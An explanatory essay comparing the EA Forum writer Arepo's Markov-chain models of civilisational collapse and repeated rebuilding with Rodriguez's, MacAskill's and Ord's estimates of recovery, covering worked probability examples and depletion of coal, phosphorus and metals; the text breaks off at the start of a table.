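# Arepo's models of civilisational collapse compared with other estimates of recovery

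## What does Arepo model, and how does it differ from asking whether we would recover?

A civilisational collapse here means a global catastrophe that leaves survivors but destroys industrial civilisation, as a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might. The subject particularly interests longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the very distant future. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99%. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what the remaining 1% would do next.

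Most writers on civilisational collapse have asked whether the survivors would recover. *Civilisation resilience*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an investigation by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who found recovery "relatively likely" even after the worst catastrophes that leave some people alive. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have asked the same question. Ord counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, only if humanity can never recover from it. His other two kinds of existential catastrophe are extinction and permanent dystopia.

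Arepo is the username of a writer on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He thinks analyses of collapse should look beyond whether we would recover. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022), which criticised the field's vocabulary, opened his sequence of posts *Courting Virgo* on 30 October 2022. He went on to propose three models of what might follow a collapse, and in 2024 he released two calculators based on them. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025), posted on 19 October 2025, makes a shorter and simpler case. It argues that each civilisation uses up the easiest resources and so makes progress harder for its successors. The Long Term Future Fund, which funds work on the long-run future, paid for the early part of the project. Arepo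 claims no specialist knowledge of what the numbers should be, and he built the calculators largely so that other people could enter their own.

### Recovery and what comes after it

Arepo is interested in what he calls flourishing, which means that humanity becomes an interstellar species and stays one for much of the time until the universe is uninhabitable. He compares three futures: humanity dies out within decades, survives on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable in about 600 million years, or spreads to other stars. He estimates that moving from the second future to the third adds vastly more value than moving from the first to the second. A civilisation that rebuilt its industry but never left Earth would therefore miss nearly all of the value he considers possible.

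This leads him to split the chance of flourishing after a collapse into two factors:

P(flourishing | collapse) = P(recovery | collapse) × P(flourishing | collapse and recovery)

The bar means "given". The split assumes that nobody reaches the stars without recovering first, which seems safe.

Asking whether we would recover also requires a definition of recovery, and the literature had not settled on one. Arepo found that writers used the word to mean the return of industry, of technology like today's, or of a space programme able to colonise other worlds. He observes that Rodriguez seems to move from current technology in her summary to industry in her detailed discussion. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* discusses recovery only as far as the first industrial revolution. A rebuilt society might also mix technologies in ways that match no date in our history. For example, *The Knowledge*,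 Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation, describes old-fashioned windmills feeding electricity into local grids.

In 2025 Arepo defined recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse, which we reached in about 1945. He counts the dangers of everything after that point, including the Cuban missile crisis, under the chance of flourishing after recovery. If recovery instead means regaining today's technology, the dangers of those eighty or so years fall under the chance of recovery. Two people could therefore give different odds of recovery while agreeing about every underlying fact.

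Arepo says that a reasonably large literature bears on the chance of recovery but that little, if any, bears on the chance of flourishing afterwards, though he has not searched exhaustively. He guesses that this is because people assume that humanity, having built a technological civilisation once, can do so as often as it needs to, and that the hard part is over once the machines are running again. He calls this view "recklessly optimistic". David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, had explicitly modelled recovery from a single collapse in an earlier analysis of nuclear war. Denkenberger knew of no work on several collapses in a row, which gives some support to Arepo's description of the gap.

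The two factors are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Michael Dickens, another Forum writer, objected in November 2025 that scarce resources seem to affect recovery itself, because they make the old level of technology harder to regain, but a society that has regained it is fine. Arepo conceded that his illustration of an apple tree stripped of its lower fruit fits recovery better than what follows. He replied that his main thesis is closer to another claim Dickens had identified, that catastrophes may repeatedly set civilisation back before it expands to the stars.

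### Measuring a collapse against extinction

To compare catastrophes, Arepo gives flourishing a single enormous value, V, next to which he ignores everything else. The expected value of being in any situation is then V multiplied by the chance of flourishing from there. Extinction costs the whole of today's expected value. A collapse costs only the difference between today's chance and the chance that remains afterwards. Dividing the one by the other gives the relative cost:

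relative cost = (P today − P after collapse) / P today

The value of an interstellar future, V, cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require an estimate of it. If today's chance of reaching that future is 50% and a collapse would cut it to 40%, the loss is 20% of the loss from extinction, and a longtermist should be indifferent between removing a 1% risk of extinction and removing a 5% risk of collapse. Good events count as negative losses. Arepo also allows for losses above 100%, when a catastrophe leads to a future worse than no future, though a model that tracks only the chance of flourishing cannot produce such a figure.

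"P today" includes the possibility that our civilisation collapses, recovers and succeeds at a later attempt. So the models have to estimate the chance of flourishing over all attempts, however many there are.

### The states and the chain

All three models from 2022 are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Arepo's chain has seven basic states.

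| State | Arepo's definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Whatever kind of life one values dies out before the Sun does, without having escaped the Earth |
| Survival | The years or decades of scrabbling after an extreme catastrophe, before life settles into a new pattern |
| Preindustrial | Technology has fallen below that of the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Technology resembles that of the first industrial revolution, with no means yet of self-inflicted collapse |
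| Time of perils | Civilisation can wreck or destroy itself and does not yet have multiple self-sustaining colonies |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements exist, far enough apart that some catastrophes would spare one of them |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies exist in at least two star systems, or are certain to |

In Arepo's models, every path eventually leads to either extinction or the interstellar state, and both are permanent. The models have no separate state for permanent stagnation or permanent dystopia. Ord treats these as existential catastrophes in their own right, but Arepo sees them mostly as slow ways of going extinct, because their main effect is to keep humanity on Earth until something kills it. He also sees no sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable collapses, because they differ only in how likely humanity is to become interstellar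 afterwards.

Arepo's results depend heavily on two assumptions. First, he is more than 98% confident that any civilisation must acquire weapons able to wreck it before it can settle other planets, because lifting a self-sustaining colony off the Earth takes far more energy than diverting an asteroid to use as a weapon. Every rebuilt civilisation therefore has to pass through its own time of perils. Second, he equates the interstellar state with existential security, where the risk of permanently losing humanity's future is close to zero. He reasons that by that stage most threats could not reach every settlement, and technologies capable of killing an interstellar species would probably have done so already. He grants that a hostile AI or a physical disaster on a cosmic scale might still destroy an interstellar civilisation.

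### The cyclical model, and an example

In the simplest of the three models, which Arepo calls cyclical, the probabilities never change, so a civilisation in its fifth time of perils has the same prospects as one in its first.

A small example shows what follows from that. The numbers are invented and the derivation is not Arepo's, though it uses nothing beyond the cyclical assumption. Suppose that a time of perils ends in flourishing with probability s = 0.4, in extinction with probability 0.2, and in collapse with probability c = 0.4. After a collapse, humanity recovers with probability r = 0.9 and otherwise dies out. Let P be the chance of flourishing eventually, counted from the start of a time of perils. Civilisation either succeeds directly or collapses and recovers, and in the latter case it stands exactly where it began, with chance P once more:

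P = s + c × r × P, so P = s / (1 − cr) = 0.4 / 0.64 = 0.625

Just after a collapse, the chance of eventual success is the chance of recovery, r, multiplied by P, the chance before the collapse. This gives 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625, a relative reduction of (0.625 − 0.5625) / 0.625, or 10%. The relative reduction is 1 − r whatever the other numbers are. If the time of perils is much deadlier, with success at 0.1, collapse at 0.7 and extinction still at 0.2, P drops to about 0.27. A collapse still reduces the chance of success by 10%, because the added danger lowers the prospects before and after the collapse in the same proportion.

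If every time of perils has the same prospects, it is enough to ask whether we would recover. Pessimism about the modern world supports Arepo's case only if later attempts have worse prospects than ours.

If our own odds stay as in the first example, but every later time of perils succeeds with probability 0.2 and ends in collapse with probability 0.6, the chance of flourishing is about 0.56 today and 0.39 after a collapse. A collapse now reduces the chance of flourishing by about 30% relative to today, up from 10%, even though the odds of recovery haven't changed. Conversely, if survivors learned enough from the disaster to handle dangerous technology better than we do, the relative reduction would be less than 1 − r, and a collapse could even raise the chance of flourishing.

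Arepo soon gave up the pure symmetry. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) drops the survival state, since Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through it, and separates our current time of perils from all future ones. Arepo gives three ways they might differ. Future civilisations could learn from a previous cataclysm and a previous technology, which might help them. They would lack nearly all of the fossil fuels that ours started on. They would also have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis and the other nuclear near misses just to get back to where we are, which makes later attempts worse even if resources never run short.

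### The decay model and the perils-focused model

The decay model adds a counter, k, to each state for the number of times civilisation has already fallen back past a major technological milestone, and the probabilities may depend on k. A user can make civilisation's prospects decline gradually from one reboot (a new technological civilisation after a collapse) to the next, or change abruptly, for example when a key resource runs out. Prospects may also improve for a while if early reboots are more cautious with weapons. Arepo expects them to worsen overall, because each civilisation uses the most accessible resources first.

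How fast the prospects decay affects what we should prioritise. If they fall steeply, humanity has only a few attempts, and giving each one a good chance matters more than speeding up recovery. A nuclear war that burned reusable materials would then be worse than a pandemic that left them intact, even if both killed the same number of people. If the prospects barely fall and each attempt has a low chance of success, humanity might go through hundreds of civilisations, and a lasting harm that cut each one's chance by a few tenths of a percent could add up to a large loss. Arepo mentions accumulating diseases and long-lived radioactive material as possible examples, but is very unsure about them.

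The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into "progress years". A civilisation in progress year 70 has the technology that 70 years of uninterrupted advance would have produced. This lets the annual risk change as technology advances, and lets a recession or small war set civilisation back a few years without causing a collapse. In Arepo's toy example, the annual risk of collapse is 0.2% and a depression sets progress back ten years. The ten extra years of exposure lower the chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers that chance by about 0.4%. This is a much smaller loss than extinction, but an event of that size could still deserve attention if it were much more likely or much easier to prevent. The model also counts settlements in the multiplanetary state, so a civilisation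 on ten planets can be safer than one on two.

### The calculators

The simple calculator is a web page built on the 2023 version of the cyclical model. The user enters a probability for each move between states and gets back the chance of becoming interstellar from each state and the relative loss from falling into it. Arepo calls it a blunt instrument. A user who thinks the third time of perils will be harder than the second has to enter a weighted average across all future times of perils. The right weights depend on how often civilisation collapses, which itself depends on the numbers entered.

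The full calculator avoids this by implementing the decay and perils-focused models together. It is a Python program with about 65 required parameters, most of which only set the shape of a few kinds of curve. The usual curve for the time of perils is S-shaped. The annual chance of an event such as extinction stays at zero until the relevant technology appears, then rises and levels off at a maximum the user sets. Another parameter stretches the curve for each reboot, so that later civilisations take longer to make the same progress. (The 2025 essay replaces most of this with one multiplier, which Arepo calls friction.) Once a civilisation has settled several planets, each new settlement reduces the risk by a fixed proportion, down to a minimum. Before the time of perils, the risk comes mainly from a small annual chance of extinction that adds up over the centuries or millennia that rebuilding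 takes.

How far small setbacks throw civilisation back matters a great deal, but Arepo did not know how to model it. Under one rule he offers, they very rarely throw it back a long way, which he thinks is too optimistic. Under another, they do so fairly often, which he thinks is too pessimistic. He also offers the average of the two. His default values draw on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, the history of world economic output and a database of published risk estimates. Many are still guesses, and he says so bluntly. He defends using them by arguing that a funder who spends only on preventing extinction has already assumed numbers of this kind without writing them down.

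### What the models leave out

Arepo assumes that a life in the far future is worth the same whether or not a collapse came before it, and he lists this as a limitation. His results therefore don't reflect whether survivors would build a crueller or kinder society. Denkenberger stopped modelling recovery explicitly because he had come to think that a nuclear war could also damage the long-term future by making global totalitarianism more likely or by giving worse values to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities. He began to estimate the total loss of future value instead. Some of the difference between his estimates of a catastrophe's harm and Arepo's may therefore come from harms that Arepo did not set out to count.

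The chain also has very little memory. It can record how many collapses have happened but not how long ago the last one was. A society that industrialises 10,000 years after a collapse would have regrown forests and an atmosphere rid of our excess carbon dioxide, while one that does so after 500 years would have neither. The chain treats both as the same state. It can account for a long-lived world government, or a time of perils that dragged on and consumed far more than usual, only by adjusting the average probabilities.

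AI is the part that Arepo models most coarsely. A risk per year describes nuclear weapons reasonably well, because they threaten every civilisation for as long as it has them. But Arepo expects that soon after AGI arrives, it will either kill everyone, make civilisation secure, or become one more powerful tool. He wanted to divide the whole chain into states before and after AGI, but did not get that far. In the meantime, he suggests that users raise the risk of extinction only in the later part of the current time of perils. That lowers today's chance of flourishing but leaves the prospects of every later civilisation unchanged, so a collapse looks less bad relative to extinction.

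## How likely and how fast is recovery, according to Rodriguez, MacAskill and Ord?

In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) introduced Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time studying whether the survivors of a collapse would recover. She considers two ways they could fail. They might all die within a generation, or they might live on for millennia without rebuilding their technology, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them.

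### Would the survivors die out?

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), considered three hypothetical catastrophes. She thinks it "exceedingly unlikely" that humanity would die out within a generation of a pandemic that killed half the population but did not damage infrastructure or the climate. She thinks extinction very unlikely after a nuclear war that killed 90%, wrecked infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter. She thinks it fairly unlikely after a war with nuclear and biological weapons that killed 99.99%, leaving about 800,000 people. (One sentence of the post has "fairly likely" here, which contradicts her summary and looks like a slip.) She expects extinction to become more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even with no damage to the climate.

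Rodriguez's main reason is that the species could survive with only 100 to 1,000 people, her estimate of the minimum viable population. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to keep the skills and supplies they need. Everyone else would have what Dartnell calls a grace period, while shops and warehouses still held usable goods. After the pandemic that killed half the population, those goods would support the billions of survivors for only several months to a year. After the worst war, they would last for years or decades, because most would spoil before the survivors could use them up.

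She also asks how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If n groups each die out independently with probability q, they all die out with probability qⁿ. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000. The chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000 if each group has a 90% chance of dying out, and 45% if each has a 99% chance. If they live in eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 17%. Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% the highest for a group of 100,000.

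This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that groups of survivors would live or die independently of each other. A nuclear winter would affect every group at once, and a single drought or attack could kill all the survivors if they were confined to, say, one part of Australia. Rodriguez acknowledges both problems but thinks survivors are unlikely to be so concentrated. She also reports spending only about an hour on each of the main questions about the 99.99% case.

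One commenter on the Forum thought the pandemic case wouldn't cause a collapse at all, since half the people would need half the food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants. Another replied that workers in critical industries might refuse to turn up during a pandemic that deadly. A third worried that some survivors would regain access to weapons of mass destruction before they restored law and order, and that after billions of deaths they might fight for revenge even when there was enough food. These comments don't make extinction look likely, but the last is a reason to be less confident than Rodriguez is.

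### Would industry arise again?

Rodriguez wrote a second post, on the risk of permanent stagnation, between October 2019 and April 2020. She published it in 2022, still as a rough draft, because other researchers were already building on it and she wanted people to be able to cite and criticise it. She warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. Dartnell supervised the research, and much of the post's account of rebuilding comes from his book.

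Rodriguez starts from a pessimistic case in which humanity has lost farming as well as industry. She expects survivors to take up farming again within years wherever the climate allows. Several isolated regions developed it within about 5,000 years of each other, after the climate stabilised at the end of the last glacial period some 11,700 years ago. This suggests that farming depends more on a mild, steady climate than on luck.

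Industry is a harder case than farming because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, which could mean it needed a rare coincidence. Rodriguez replies that we should expect only one industrial revolution even if the conditions for it are fairly common. By the eighteenth century, goods and ideas moved around the world quickly enough for British methods to spread before another region could industrialise on its own. Farming could begin several times because early societies had so little contact.

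The societies that came close to industrialising are hard to interpret too. Rome had growing coal production, extensive trade and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had the blast furnace, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Either might have industrialised with better luck, or both may have lacked something that only Britain had.

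Historians disagree about which conditions industrialisation required. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough, in which case it could have happened a thousand years or more earlier. Others think it also required abundant natural resources, which extractive empires could obtain. A third group adds institutions and a culture that rewarded invention, perhaps with further help from cheap coal and high wages. Rodriguez adopts the third view to be cautious. Even on that view, we can't tell from one case whether Britain's combination of conditions arose later than we should expect or much earlier.

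### How long would it take?

She therefore tries two assumptions. In the first, industry appears about as early as it did in half of all re-runs of history, and she takes the average wait after the start of farming to be 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. In the second, Britain was lucky, and only a tenth of re-runs produce industry so soon. The average wait is then 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000. Both use an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of industrialising in any given year never changes. (A 50% chance within 10,000 years would strictly imply an average of about 14,400, but the difference hardly affects her results.)

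The survivors would not be starting from nothing, so Rodriguez estimates how much faster or slower each difference would make them.

| What differs from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth, helped by basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
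| Possible cultural hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Rodriguez's overall range is 3 to 90 times faster. A footnote describes this as the sum of the multipliers, which would be about 9 to 18, but she evidently multiplied them, which gives 2.7 to 90. The average wait then falls from 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, or from 90,000 years to between 1,000 and 33,000.

Rodriguez spends much of the draft defending the smaller numbers in the table. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books kept dry can last for centuries. People have lost useful skills before, even with examples in front of them. Islanders in what is now Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and builders mostly forgot how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon still stood in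 Rome. Rodriguez replies that neither group had books like ours, though she accepts that tacit skills would be harder to recover.

Institutions make the largest difference but have the least evidence. Rodriguez points out that some political and religious norms have lasted for millennia, and asks how much faster Europe might have got through the Middle Ages with the scientific method. She calls this part of her estimate very speculative. Property rights and a habit of experiment might help people who rebuild within a few centuries, but they are much less likely to survive 30,000 years among hunter-gatherers. The same is true of books and scrap metal. All these advantages would help most in the early years, so a constant multiplier probably makes quick recoveries look too slow and slow ones too fast.

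Some readers thought even Rodriguez's fast estimates were too slow. One allowed a century to reach something like ancient Athens and a second century to reach industry, because people who knew that aeroplanes were possible would put money and effort into building them. By the time of her 2021 interview, Wiblin and Harris were giving her best guess as a couple of thousand years at most. She said in the interview that a population that had lost 90% of its people could recover its old size in about a century at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a slower rate.

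### From a waiting time to a probability

To turn these waits into odds of recovery, Rodriguez asks whether a natural disaster would kill everyone first. Let T be the average number of years until industry returns and λ the chance of natural extinction each year. If both chances stay constant, recovery happens at a rate of 1/T a year and extinction at a rate of λ. The probability that recovery comes first is its share of the combined rate:

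P(recovery) = (1/T) / (1/T + λ) = 1 / (1 + λT)

She doesn't print this formula, but it reproduces her table.

| Scenario | Average wait in years | Chance of recovery if λ = 1/870,000 | Chance of recovery if λ = 1/14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything takes as long as the first time | 300,000 | 74% | 4.5% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as before | 10,000 | 99% | 58% |
| Best guess, with the speed-up | 100–3,700 | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
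| Pessimistic guess, with the speed-up | 1,000–33,000 | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
| Pessimistic guess, without help from institutions | 10,000–165,000 | 84–99% | 8–58% |

The last row is a calculation made here, not one of Rodriguez's. Without the multiplier for institutions, the speed-up runs from 0.54 to 9, so at the slow end rebuilding takes longer than it did the first time. The lowest figure at the milder extinction risk falls from 97% to about 84%. (Her 97% and 32% come from a wait of 30,000 years, which is 90,000 divided by exactly three.)

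Rodriguez's headline range of 97% to 99.99% uses only the milder risk. Both rates come from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who inferred limits on the risk of natural extinction from how long humans have already survived. From the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens*, they concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gave a probable limit of 1 in 870,000. The harsher column is therefore close to a worst case. At the intermediate limit of 1 in 87,000, the chance of recovery with a wait of 30,000 years is 74%.

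If the milder rate is right, the speed of recovery hardly affects its probability, which would fall below 90% only if the average wait exceeded about 97,000 years. A reader who thinks Rodriguez is wrong by a factor of ten about how much books or institutions would help may therefore still end up close to her conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes industry will return eventually if people survive long enough. If there were a 20% chance that it could never return, the chance of recovery could not exceed 80%, however long people survived. One commenter made a similar objection, arguing that more expensive fuel and minerals might prevent industry from returning rather than just delay it. The economy might never grow faster than the population, so any gains would go into feeding more people at the same low standard of living.

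In 2022, Rodriguez gave a similar argument as her biggest reason for having become more pessimistic. She had come to worry that human-caused warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no revised probability, but the first row of her table gives some idea of the effect of such a delay. Even at the lower extinction risk, a wait of 300,000 years reduces the chance of recovery to 74%. Anyone quoting her 97% estimate should mention that she later became more pessimistic.

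### MacAskill's and Ord's estimates

MacAskill estimates the odds of recovery directly, without a model of this kind. In the extended notes to *What We Owe the Future*, which Arepo quotes, he puts them at 95% or more with current natural resources, and below 90% if we have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Losing those fuels would at least double his estimate of the chance that recovery fails, from 5% or less to more than 10%. In December 2025 he put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million survivors. His odds look much like Rodriguez's, but he advised her on the project, so they aren't independent support for hers.

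Ord's best-known estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), are of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, not the chance of recovery from a collapse. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, and about 1 in 6 in total. Because he counts a collapse only if humanity can never recover from it, his low figure for nuclear war could mean that he thinks war is unlikely or that survivors would probably recover.

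Arepo thinks extinction must make up most of the risk Ord describes. Ord rates the existential risk from nuclear war and climate change far below that from AI and engineered pandemics, yet he presumably doesn't think a nuclear or climate catastrophe is dozens of times less likely to happen. The gap makes sense if AI and pandemics could kill everyone, while nuclear war and climate change would nearly always leave survivors who rebuild.

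A rough calculation supports him on nuclear war. Arepo cites published estimates of its probability, from 0.02% to 0.38% a year, or about 2% to 32% over a century. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 is also right, only 0.3% to 5% of nuclear wars would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The share of collapses that prove permanent could be higher, because many nuclear wars would not cause a collapse. Ord has said he kept his estimate low partly because he knew of no established way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. The inference is weaker for AI, because a permanent dystopia under a hostile system would count towards Ord's 1 in 10 even if humanity survived.

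*The Precipice* recounts that after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the printed record of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they expected enough libraries to survive in university towns that no one would bomb. On climate, Ord argues that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal areas where people could live without air conditioning. This addresses the worry about extinction but not Rodriguez's worry about farming. In 2024 he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst projections and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds.

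Forecasters on Metaculus were less confident than any of the three. Arepo's 2024 figures from the site were a 69% chance of recovery and a wait of 1,381 years. The wait falls well within Rodriguez's best-guess range, but the probability is far lower than hers. By her formula, natural extinction during a wait that long would account for at most 9 percentage points of the 31% chance of failure, even at the harsher rate. The forecasters must also have considered other causes of failure, such as permanent stagnation or further man-made disasters.

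### What Arepo disputes

In an exchange under his 2025 essay, Arepo wrote that he had no strong view on how hard recovery would be. He is concerned that those who work on existential risk treat it as trivial given enough time, when many people who have studied the question think it could be very hard.

He objects that Rodriguez's estimate covers only a single recovery, and that her detailed argument takes civilisation only to about the industry of the early nineteenth century. If getting from there to today's technology took a few more centuries, the added risk of natural extinction would be negligible. The objection matters more if a society could reach steam power and then get stuck because it lacked the fuel or minerals for the next stage. Her calculation also excludes man-made dangers, which is reasonable for a society that has not yet reached the technology of 1945 but omits the dangers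 that come afterwards.

The two agree about repeated collapses. Rodriguez thinks we have enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but finds it "much less obvious" that we could rebuild after many collapses, at least with technologies like today's.

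## Would used-up resources make each rebuilding harder?

Rodriguez doubts that we could rebuild many times, and Arepo's 2025 essay starts from the same worry. People mine the richest deposits first, so a later society has to dig deeper, work poorer ore or do without. Burning coal destroys it, while copper and phosphorus survive use but end up scattered so thinly over land and sea that recovering them takes a great deal of energy. Arepo calls this resource entropy and considers it inevitable. How much it would slow rebuilding varies by resource, and much of the evidence is limited.

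### Coal

Rodriguez accepts that we have burned the fossil fuels that were easiest to extract, but thinks enough remain for survivors to industrialise again. Her example is the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in Wyoming, the largest coal mine in the world, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That was double the output of all Great Britain in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. Because it is a surface mine, she thinks survivors could mine the coal without particularly advanced technology.

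She compares yearly outputs, but an industrialising society needs a supply that lasts for generations. Peabody, which owns the mine, lists reserves of 1.23 billion tons on its web page *North Antelope Rochelle Mine*, down from an older figure of 1.61 billion in Global Energy Monitor's *North Antelope Rochelle Coal Mine*. Those reserves would last 19 years at the mine's 2025 output of 65 million tons, about 25 years at Britain's 1850 output, and less than four years at Britain's 1913 peak of 292 million tonnes, a figure from Our World in Data. The mine could help to start an industrial revolution, but its coal would run out before the revolution was complete.

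This is only one mine, and reserves include only coal that a company expects to extract at a profit, so there may be much more in the ground. But Peabody's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), describes an operation that depends on draglines, bulldozers, trucks and railways. Survivors with picks and carts would get far less out each year. The output figures are solid, but they don't measure how much coal a society with early industrial tools could reach worldwide, and Rodriguez doesn't estimate it.

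She suggests charcoal as a supplement, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal. She says coal displaced it because coal was easier to get than timber. Dartnell is less optimistic. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer to whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The main obstacle is heat, because smelting metal and making glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser all require high temperatures, which fossil fuels mostly provide today. He thinks the best hope is to burn wood and get other energy from renewable sources.

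Brazil offers some support for this. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels* reports, from Dartnell's work, that Brazilian firms turn fast-growing eucalyptus into charcoal and use it in blast furnaces to make pig iron. So charcoal can supply a large iron industry. But Brazil also has oil, modern machinery and foreign trade, so its example doesn't prove that a country could industrialise on charcoal from the start. Dartnell also doubts that survivors could make new solar panels early on, because the process resembles making computer chips.

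Older machines could generate some electricity. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. She estimates that an average European's way of life takes 40,000 a year, so a society living as Europeans do now would need almost one such windmill per person. It could industrialise on much less, but nobody in this debate has worked out how much less. Arepo has quoted Dartnell's doubts about industry without coal, but admits he can't tell how likely Dartnell thinks it is that such industry would never develop.

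### Phosphorus

Crops need phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. Survivors could get nitrogen from manure and potassium from wood ash, but much of the phosphorus that farmers spread on fields washes away. They could use crushed bones on a small scale, though industrial farming would require mined phosphate. Rodriguez rejects the claim that we are running out, and expects supplies to be ample for at least several centuries.

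In 2022 Arepo estimated that the remaining phosphorus would last very roughly 260 to 1,390 years at current rates of use. He thought this might be enough for 2 to 14 civilisations, if each used phosphorus about as fast as we do and spent 100 to 200 years in its time of perils. Dividing the supply by 100 years gives 2.6 to 13.9 civilisations, which is close to his range, but dividing by 200 years gives 1.3 to 7, so the bottom of his range should be closer to one.

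Arepo and Rodriguez hardly disagree here, since several centuries of phosphorus could be enough for one rebuilding but not for five. The size of the supply is more disputed. John Halstead, a researcher who advised Arepo on his models, estimates that using up all the reserves would take at least 6,000 years. Denkenberger points out that even a tenfold rise in the price of phosphorus would barely affect the price of food. That is reassuring for a rich modern economy, but poor farmers in a society without mining machinery might not be able to pay ten times as much. Arepo is also unsure whether even the second civilisation could develop the technology to use the relatively poor ore we would leave.

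Sulphur may be a better example of what depletion would do. Chemists need it to make sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertilisers, batteries and much else. Rodriguez says we have already extracted most of the sulphur from easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but would need to know more chemistry. This would delay rebuilding but not stop it, provided survivors could relearn the chemistry from books.

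### Metals

Arepo makes two claims about metals. The first is that within perhaps 500 years of a collapse, much of the metal we have ever refined would have corroded into thinly spread particles. The figure comes from Alan Weisman's popular book *The World Without Us*, but the passage Arepo quotes describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans still solid after 500 years. It gives no corrosion rate for the ordinary steel in buildings and vehicles. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years. Arepo says he found it surprisingly hard to find practical corrosion figures outside industrial settings, and couldn't tell which of the published conditions best resembled an abandoned city.

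His second claim is that a society living on scrap would lose most of it within a couple of centuries through recycling. He cites a 2015 report that about 8% of the material entering a steel furnace is lost, and a 2004 report with losses of 9% to 50% for various alloys. Much of the lost material ends up in slag, and people can recover metal from slag by using more energy. He therefore assumes a loss of 5% each time and guesses that people would recycle the average piece of metal every ten years. After n rounds, 0.95ⁿ of the metal is left, so half is gone after about 13.5 rounds, or 135 years.

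Some measurements support the figure for the loss per round, but the ten years between rounds is a guess, and the result depends on it just as much. If people recycled metal every 40 years instead, half would be left after 540 years. The calculation also assumes that scrap is their main source of metal, whereas Rodriguez expects survivors to relearn how to smelt ore once the scrap runs out. Arepo offers the numbers only to illustrate the principle. He thinks it matters more whether a collapse sets technology back by decades or by centuries.

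### The friction model

Arepo illustrates the combined effect with a parable about a civilisation that gets all its food from one very tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If the civilisation falls and loses its ladders, its successors have to start again with short ladders and a tree that is bare at the bottom.

His model turns the extra difficulty into extra time. Let r now stand for the yearly risk that a civilisation in its time of perils causes its own collapse, and N for the number of years it needs to get from the start of that period to the stars. To succeed at this attempt, it has to avoid collapse in every one of those years:

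P(success) = (1 − r)^N

Friction, f, multiplies the time needed after each collapse. The second civilisation needs N × f years, the third N × f², and the kth N × f^(k−1).

Suppose r is 0.1% and N is 120 years. We have been in our time of perils for 80 years, so 40 remain, and our chance of getting through them is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. A second civilisation would have to get through the whole period, and would do so more slowly. The table gives its chances for several values of friction, at this yearly risk and at Arepo's two higher estimates.

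| Civilisation | Years still to get through | r = 0.1% | r = 0.3% | r = 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
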